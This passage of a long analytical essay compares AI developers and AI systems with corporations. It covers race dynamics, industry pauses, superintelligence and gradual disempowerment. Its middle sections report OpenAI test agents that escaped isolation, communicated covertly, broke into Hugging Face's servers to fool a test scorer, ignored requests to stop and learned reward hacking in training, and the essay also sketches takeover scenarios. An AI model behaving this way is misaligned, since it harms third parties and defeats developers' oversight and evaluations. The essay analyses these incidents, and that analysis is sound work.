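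Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. In the game, one cautious company still halves the public's loss, so this argument alone doesn't justify racing. It justifies racing only if a leading company can make its rivals safer, for example through a "race to the top" on safety, and would lose that influence by falling behind.

The money at stake has grown quickly. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts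 it can't cancel. He puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

Even the lower figure is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. Like the debts in Hagens's theory, these contracts commit Anthropic to payments it can comfortably make only if it keeps growing. But the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so a delay of a few weeks wouldn't threaten its survival.

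Shareholders can't easily punish Anthropic for being too careful either. A single special share gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so nobody can take the company over against their wishes. If Anthropic drops more commitments, the cause will have to be competition for customers, researchers and capital, or the founders' own choices. The filing gives some support to competition as the cause. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

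### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

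OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, or 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure. They added that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards.

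The prediction that no company will stop alone is therefore false if taken literally. A weaker version could still be true, that no company will stop for long enough to lose its position. But its defenders could dismiss any pause as too short unless they say beforehand how long a pause would disprove it.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks more costly, because OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that during testing the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. But businesses would be unlikely to want such a model, so ordinary concern for customers could explain the decision.

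Each company may also have been less alone in pausing than it seems. In August, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement existed (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). If each company could see that its rivals had also slowed, it lost less by pausing than the one-round game suggests.

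### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could move too fast for anyone to control, and says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone together. They didn't promise to slow down themselves or ask their employers to. The letter is evidence that senior people at these companies want a way out of the race, though hardly that the pressure to compete is weak.

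Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
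3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step provides the verification that cooperation needs in the repeated game, and the others would provide the agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that withholds a model while continuing its research protects the public from misuse but still competes to develop more capable AI.

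The companies also kept releasing products. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a cheaper Claude model, a new ChatGPT interface and a Google workplace agent, announced on 7 or 8 October. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who wanted to slow the growth of capabilities rather than the sale of finished models, but it means customers noticed little.

Critics objected that competitors who agree to slow down are forming a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new companies far more than Anthropic. The objection is serious because the agreement that would free the two companies in the game resembles those that competition law forbids. If two bakers agree to stop competing on price, they benefit, but their customers lose the lower prices. The case for allowing AI companies to cooperate has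 to rest on the public's loss of 12, and it would be stronger if somebody other than the companies set the terms.

The companies soon settled for less than they had asked for. On 29 September the heads or senior officers of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the accord requires only the kinds of controls the companies already had and contains no deadlines or means of enforcement.

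### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed the run without claiming a large lead, which is more than its February policy seems to have required.

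UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

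Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these measures would slow AI. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These figures are very uncertain because they come from a model of events that haven't happened. They also leave out lost sales, and a company that launches its next model six weeks late could lose customers even if the delay does little for safety.

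Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to investors in the S-1, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the day Amodei published his essay. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but they plainly weren't alarmed.

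### Restraint, legal protection or a cheap delay

The companies may have paused out of restraint, to protect themselves against lawsuits and regulation, or because the delays were too short to lose them market share. More than one explanation can be true, since a company can sincerely choose a pause that does little harm to its business.

A desire for legal protection would explain OpenAI's pauses well, since both followed incidents that outsiders could sue over or regulators could investigate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had spent weeks looking into how AI companies contain their agents and disclose failures before its inquiry became public on 30 September. Legal protection explains Anthropic's six-week delay less well. Amodei said that no incident had caused it. He also argues, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s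 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to limit its liability would argue that compliance should protect it.

Internal records could help show why the companies paused. If lawyers proposed the pauses and ended them once the legal risk had passed, the companies were protecting themselves. Restraint is the better explanation if engineers set a safety target and managers waited until the engineers had met it. Sales figures are also relevant because the prediction concerns only commitments that weaken a company's market position, so a pause during which a company loses no customers doesn't test it.

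The best evidence so far of an AI company giving up a competitive advantage through restraint concerns Anthropic's Mythos model. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic accepted this delay in the same year that it dropped its written promise to pause. However, the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters. That was slow for Anthropic, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of some of its other models and to a strong competitor.

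A better test of the prediction may come in January. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security. If he does so while a rival releases a better model and takes Anthropic's customers, that will be strong evidence against the prediction. If he starts the run with the security work unfinished because a rival has pulled ahead, the prediction will look right.

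Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened. Tech Trenches points out that both the original date and the new one come from Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could check them, but thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, did find several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

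### Rival states

Governments might push AI companies to race even if nobody made a profit from AI, because competition for military advantage creates the same incentive to race as competition for market share. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

In September 2026, company heads called for a slower pace, and Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic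 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, even though such restrictions reduce American chipmakers' sales. The profit motive alone doesn't easily explain why governments impose these restrictions.

Military demand can also weaken safeguards directly. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later listed the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That same February, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which would have slowed its models' progress. But it kept the bans, which restricted only what some customers could do with the models, at the risk of losing a very large customer.

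The effects of commercial and military rivalry are hard to separate while both push in the same direction. Commercial competition would be to blame if the United States and China agreed on a slowdown that each could verify and companies still cut corners to beat one another. State rivalry would be to blame if companies sought binding limits and governments refused out of fear of each other. The events of September look more like the second case, although a company risks little by asking for limits it expects the government to refuse.

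AI development therefore fits Schmachtenberger's view that rivalry is the root problem and growth a by-product better than it fits Hagens's emphasis on growth. Rivalry also affects which remedies can work. Making companies pay for accidents could end a race between companies, but no court can make a great power pay for the risks it imposes on everyone else. States have had more success with inspection, as when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch them destroy nuclear missiles under a 1987 treaty.

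## What AI systems can do that corporations cannot

Rivalry can make AI developers careless, but careless companies and governments are an old problem. Whether AI adds a new kind of danger depends on what the systems themselves can do. One way to tell which of their differences from companies matter is to look at what restrains companies now. Companies' staff can refuse to commit crimes, they usually act slowly enough for governments to respond, they need customers, and courts can fine them and imprison their managers. By this test, AI brings a new kind of danger if it can do great harm and these restraints don't work on it.

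### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

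Of the forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes, companies come closest to the collective one. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing group, so companies only partly fit it.

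Corporations hardly have the speed form of superintelligence. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this by distinguishing *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from *latency*, the time it takes to complete one piece. A thousand clerks can add up a million numbers much faster than one clerk because each can take a share, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one. Hiring therefore raises a company's throughput, but its latency can't fall below that of its people, and meetings usually make it worse. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. Any advantage the company has over its employee in handling theft comes from the months it spent working out procedures beforehand.

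Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of what makes companies controllable. Software might not be slow. According to *Superintelligence 5*, digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons. A program might need many more steps than a brain, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, but a much smaller speedup would still matter. A program that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do 200 years of thinking in the two years a regulator spent writing a rule.

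The quality form is harder to judge. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Nobody can test this, and Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann's help with the mathematics. Still, on some problems many ordinary minds clearly don't match an exceptional one.

### A company's best idea

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player, but it wouldn't play much better than that person, and it would lose to the world champion. He thinks business strategy is more like Go than like designing an aircraft. He says companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive.

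Miles uses a simple model to show how much a group gains by choosing its best idea. Each person proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The average quality of the best idea then rises with the size of the group:

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

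Miles gives lower figures, around 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation of about half that size. Either way, each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The best idea from a thousand people is, on average, so good that one person would match it only about once in 1,700 attempts, but it is still an idea that a person could have had.

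The model overstates what companies can do, as Miles says, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognize the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. If an employee of Yudkowsky's company had suggested it, a manager would almost certainly have rejected it.

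This limit is weaker when ideas are easy to test. A drug company can screen a hundred thousand compounds and find one that works before anyone understands why. Nobody can screen options this way when deciding whether to start a war or buy a rival.

AlphaGo is also an awkward example for separating companies from AI, because a company built it. In 2016, Google's subsidiary DeepMind did what Yudkowsky's imaginary company couldn't do in 2010, by writing a program that played Go better than anyone it could hire. To keep his comparison simple, Miles leaves out companies that use AI. In practice, an AI's owner can do whatever the AI can do, as long as the owner controls it. That supports the claim that AI strengthens the growth economy. The differences between companies and AI matter to the third claim mainly when the owner loses control.

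### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky also mentions a real game between a crowd and one person. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. His opponents, called the World Team, had a day for each move and played whichever one got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team resigned in October, after 62 moves.

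In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Nielsen (2007) treats the same game as evidence of how well groups can think. Nobody on the World Team was as good as Kasparov, and most were far worse. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov said he put more effort into this game than any other and often couldn't tell who was winning.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers. She collected the best analysis from the public forum and several grandmasters, and organized it into a tree of possible moves and replies that everyone could consult. From the 10th move to the 50th, the team always played what she recommended. Kasparov would normally have beaten her easily. In an earlier game of this kind, the crowd was less well coordinated, and the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat it soundly.

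Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after the World Team's 50th move. The team made the losing mistake on its 54th move, this time on Krush's advice. Kasparov also read the team's forum throughout the game, an advantage that a company's rivals don't usually have.

Nielsen is right that the World Team played better than any of its members could have, so the game is poor evidence that a group can't exceed its best person. But it does suggest that the gain from working as a group is limited and takes time to achieve. Tens of thousands of people, with a day for every move and some help from chess software, came close to matching Kasparov. With five minutes for the whole game, they would have had no time to confer. By contrast, IBM's Deep Blue computer had already beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, and chess programs later became too strong for any group of people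 to beat.

### Work that divides well

Most of what companies do, unlike chess, can be divided into parts small enough for one person to do, which is why companies greatly exceed individuals at it. Like Stross, Yudkowsky gives the example of Boeing, which can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any person who works there.

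Companies can be dangerous without being brilliant, because the damage that worries Hagens doesn't require brilliance. An oil company can contribute to warming by drilling ten thousand wells with ten thousand competent crews.

This is a weaker defence of the third claim. Taking power from people who resist is a contest, in which the quality and speed of decisions matter more than the number of parts the work is divided into. AI is also not limited to the kinds of task that companies do badly, since an operator who can run thousands of copies of a program can also divide the work on an aircraft among them.

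### Staff with aims of their own

Companies consist of people who want things besides profit. In List and Pettit's account, a company can have aims that its members don't share, but it can act on them only through those members. Yudkowsky says that tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but that even their staff might balk at being turned into paperclips.

The interests of managers and companies also diverge in less exotic cases. Suppose a company would profit from murdering a rival's chief executive. The shareholders would get much of the benefit, but the managers who arranged the murder would risk prison, so they have a strong reason not to do it.

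This restraint is real but unreliable. Enough staff at the German chemical company IG Farben cooperated for it to use slave labour to build a factory at Auschwitz. An American court convicted 13 of the company's managers after the war.

Human staff also limit how much a company can improve its own thinking. Few companies use even known methods such as internal *prediction markets*, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might be able to improve its own program.

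| | A company | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Must recruit and train each employee, and can't duplicate the best one | Can run as many copies of the best model as there are computers for |
| Speed | No faster than its people when each step depends on the last | Potentially much faster than people, without rest |
| Internal loyalty | Staff have their own interests and consciences, and can resign or go to the police | Copies start out with the same tendencies, though they can still conflict |
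| Dependence on people | Stops if staff leave or customers stop buying | Needs no wages or customers of its own, but relies on people for computers and electricity |
| Exposure to law | Courts can fine the company and imprison its managers | Courts can punish only the people or companies responsible for it |

Copying and speed together could also remove the restraint that rivals impose. A company operates among other companies and governments whose people think about as fast as its own. Yudkowsky imagines an AI project that is two months ahead of the next one. If its system thought 100 times as fast as people, it could do almost 17 years of human thinking in those two months.

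Yudkowsky says it would be "derailing" to argue that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. That is a fair objection to someone who uses the third claim to dismiss the risk from AI, as Alexander thought Chiang was doing, but not to Hagens, who thinks both are dangerous. Yudkowsky's list of differences also has a weakness, because nearly all of it describes what a superintelligence could do, and until recently there was little to check it against.

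### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than its products have. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. Agents stuck on difficult tasks found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

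OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in that July mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had explained the break-in as an attempt to get the test's answers, but many agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them, though OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI says the whole effort did nothing for their scores.

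The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked at one week of activity. They also relied heavily on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which may not always show what caused an action. But the investigators' explanation fits what the agents did, since an agent whose only goal was to find answers would have had little reason to continue for days after finding them.

The incident provides some evidence for most rows of the table. The agents were fast. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after they had gained access to Hugging Face's servers. But part of that delay was an ordinary human failure. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, and OpenAI says its current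 monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

Some agents also showed an unusual loyalty, running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Few employees would get themselves sacked to help a stranger in another department. But the agents weren't the perfectly cooperative copies that Yudkowsky pictured, since they also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop. Something like a conscience restrained a few, who refused to join the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". But according to Wijk and colleagues, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly took part.

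Nobody can prosecute the agents, though Hugging Face could sue OpenAI. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop them by ending the test. Some familiar restraints had therefore weakened in this incident, but people kept the most important one, the ability to switch the system off.

### A market goal or a goal from training

If the agents were pursuing a market goal, the break-in was a familiar kind of danger carried out with a new tool, and better incentives for companies would largely deal with it. But if their goal arose in training, the same thing could happen in an organization with no interest in profit.

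The market explanation seems weak at first. A corporate spy steals things that a company can use or sell. These agents were trying to find out how a scorer worked, and nobody would have profited if they had succeeded. OpenAI ended up worse off, since it paused some training and delayed other work.

Training explains the goal much better. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that the model had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, the model was asked to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. An agent with that history might well look for the scorer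 when it meets a task it can't do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These agents' objective was to get a pass mark, in the sense that a thermostat or a company has an objective. But commercial pressure could still help to explain why they had that objective and why nobody stopped them. Similarly, cost-cutting may explain why nobody replaced a leaking valve at a chemical plant, even though it doesn't explain why the gas is poisonous. OpenAI had working monitors that it hadn't extended to this test, and its published account doesn't establish whether haste was the reason.

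### Whether machines inherit the market's goals

A defender of the third claim can go further and argue that the goals models learn in training come indirectly from the market. Companies decide what training rewards, and they have a strong incentive to reward what sells. Customers want agents that persist until hard jobs are finished, and OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the break-in. A company in a race doesn't have time to check every training task for loopholes. The market then selects among the finished models, as Alchian's market selects among firms. On this view, an agent that tries to fool a scorer is like a school that keeps weak pupils out of an exam, and Hagens is right that aligning the models won't be enough while the institutions around them stay the same.

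This is the best argument for the third claim, and it probably explains much of how today's systems behave. But it assumes that a system ends up pursuing what its makers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped them because sugar provided energy. People now sweeten drinks with chemicals that contain almost no energy, and they use contraceptives. Many know what natural selection favoured but don't make it their goal.

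Training has a similar gap. Suppose one agent tries to do each task properly, while another tries to pass by any means. They train on 100 tasks, two of which are impossible to do properly but easy to pass by cheating. The first agent passes 98 and the second passes all 100, so training favours the second. If a careful developer finds and removes the two bad tasks, both agents pass all 98 that remain, and their scores no longer favour either one. The agents will behave differently only when somebody gives them a task that they can't do properly.

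Commercial pressure strongly affects the first problem, because finding bad tasks takes time and money. The second would remain even for a nonprofit developer with unlimited time. A developer can reduce it by including impossible tasks and rewarding agents that stop and say so, as OpenAI is now doing. Doing so distinguishes the two agents in this situation, but not in situations that nobody thought to include.

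Some evidence suggests that the problem doesn't depend on profit. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit in 2016, when its system circled targets instead of finishing a boat race. But that system pursued what its designers had rewarded, so it shows only that non-profits choose bad proxies too. The agents of July 2026 are closer to what Soares has in mind. Each had its own task to pass, yet some gave up their chance of passing to help the others. OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication began when agents trained to work in teams carried those habits into settings where they were supposed to work alone. If so, nobody chose that behaviour for those settings, and no customer had asked for it.

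Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But an AI's goal can differ from the one its developers intended without being deadly. Developers can also test and retrain a model, and natural selection has no equivalent. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. The reduction is encouraging, but it is less reassuring for a system that runs in millions of copies.

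Companies train today's models, but the third claim holds only if the danger would go away, or become familiar, once someone without a profit motive did the training. There is little reason to expect that. A non-profit or a state would use the same methods and face the same gap between what it rewarded and what it got. They might differ from a company in how long they would keep testing. A non-profit without rivals could test for years, while a state in an arms race might test for less time than OpenAI did.

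## What happens when the economy needs people less

Markets and states have served people partly because they have depended on them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its taxpayers runs out of money. If AI let machines replace people in all these roles, an already misaligned economy would lose one of its main restraints, even if the machines had no goals of their own and obeyed their owners.

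This position falls between the view that AI only strengthens the growth economy and the view that it brings an entirely new danger. Institutions have always pursued profit and power at people's expense, and have always needed people's help to do it.

Being needed protects workers only if they can refuse to work. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them very cruelly. English labourers did much better after the Black Death, when the survivors could leave a landlord for one who paid more. People can also be protected when their labour isn't needed. Few employers want pensioners' labour, but rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote and because the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day. The argument therefore depends on AI weakening people's votes and social ties as well as their wages.

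### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to show this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states are currently fairly well aligned with human interests, which is more generous than Hagens would be. People keep these systems aligned partly deliberately, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because the systems depend on human work and thought.

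Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at about 60 percent and consumer spending at about 70 percent of output, close to the American figures. Firms therefore mostly make things that workers and their families want. Earlier machines replaced physical and routine work, and people moved into jobs that needed judgement. AI could take those jobs too. People would then have less to spend, and firms would respond less to what they want. In a mild version, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. In a severe version, automated firms bid up the price of land and electricity until people can't afford enough of either.

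Culture depends on people because they invent ideas, pass them on and live with the results. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. If AI systems write most of the stories, recommend what to read and keep lonely people company, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hear it.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak or resign. A state with automated police and administrators would no longer depend on their cooperation. If it taxed AI companies instead of wages, it would also have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content.

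Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Suppose voters want a law that protects human jobs. Companies that have already automated can spend their profits on lobbying against it and on media that make it look backward. The government, worried about falling behind a rival country, drops the law. The companies then automate further and have more to spend on the next campaign. People can normally use one system to correct another, but here all of them weaken together.

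All of this could happen without AI systems plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. For example, an AI that faithfully serves a tobacco company will help sell cigarettes.

### Companies that trade mainly with each other

Andrew Critch, who researches risks from AI, had described an extreme form of the economic part in March 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web" that begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Companies that let the software run everything close deals faster, and the others fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing then start to trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need without outside suppliers.

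For a while people do well, with cheap goods for consumers and generous retirement packages for workers who lose their jobs. This makes the companies hard to stop, because courts applying American competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. By the time people realize that the companies are pursuing production for its own sake, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

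Critch tells the story in several versions. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and banks may fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing slower producers out. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. This is close to Flint's idea of an optimizer, which also returns to its course after a disturbance.

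Nobody is in charge of the production web or of Hagens's superorganism. The superorganism consists of people who work, borrow and shop. It can make them miserable, but it would collapse if most of them died. The production web could keep running after losing all its people, but it would still need energy, as well as machines that can mine, build and repair other machines without help, which nobody has yet.

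The story is weakest in explaining how the owners lose control. Boards might give up control to save time. Suppose a board spends a week checking each large contract, while a rival's software signs in a minute. The board drops the checks to keep up, although every board would prefer that they all kept them. The software still follows instructions, but the board gives it fewer. But an owner can collect dividends without checking contracts, as anyone with an index fund does today. Speed therefore explains why owners would stop supervising their companies much better than it explains why the companies would stop paying them.

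### Doubling output while wages fall

An economy can grow while its workers get poorer. If total income rises from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent, workers' income falls from 60 to 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |

If workers own no capital, they lose 20. A tax of 12.5 percent on income from capital would replace that (20 out of 160), and so would giving workers an eighth of the capital. The owners would keep 140, still 3.5 times their earlier income. Keeping workers at 60 percent of total income would require a much larger tax. They would need 120, which is 80 more than their wages, so the tax would have to take half of all income from capital.

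Workers who already owned a sixth of the capital would need no help, because their income would total 66.7 both before the change (60 in wages and 6.7 from capital) and after it (40 in wages and 26.7 from capital). But the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 percent of the country's shares.

Making up the loss is therefore affordable, and it gets easier as output grows. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where AI cuts the pay of the workers it can replace and raises the pay of those it helps. A transfer from the workers who gain to those who lose can leave everyone better off. The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, which makes redistribution look easier than it is.

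Who holds wealth depends heavily on whether the money comes from taxes on income or from ownership. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) measures wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Without intervention, it was about 0.63. A wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15, but an income tax that paid for a universal basic income hardly changed it. Debt exploded when the government promised a basic income but taxed too little. These results hold only under the simulation's assumptions, but the difference between the two taxes makes sense, since people who spend their basic income on rent still own nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore considers "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in the machines, alongside a capital tax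 that pays for a basic income.

The harder problem is political. Suppose the government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 10 percent. If total wages fall from 60 to 40 while income from capital rises from 40 to 160, tax revenue rises from 22 to 28, but the share from wages falls from 82 percent to 43 percent. A general strike would then cost the government a smaller share of its revenue.

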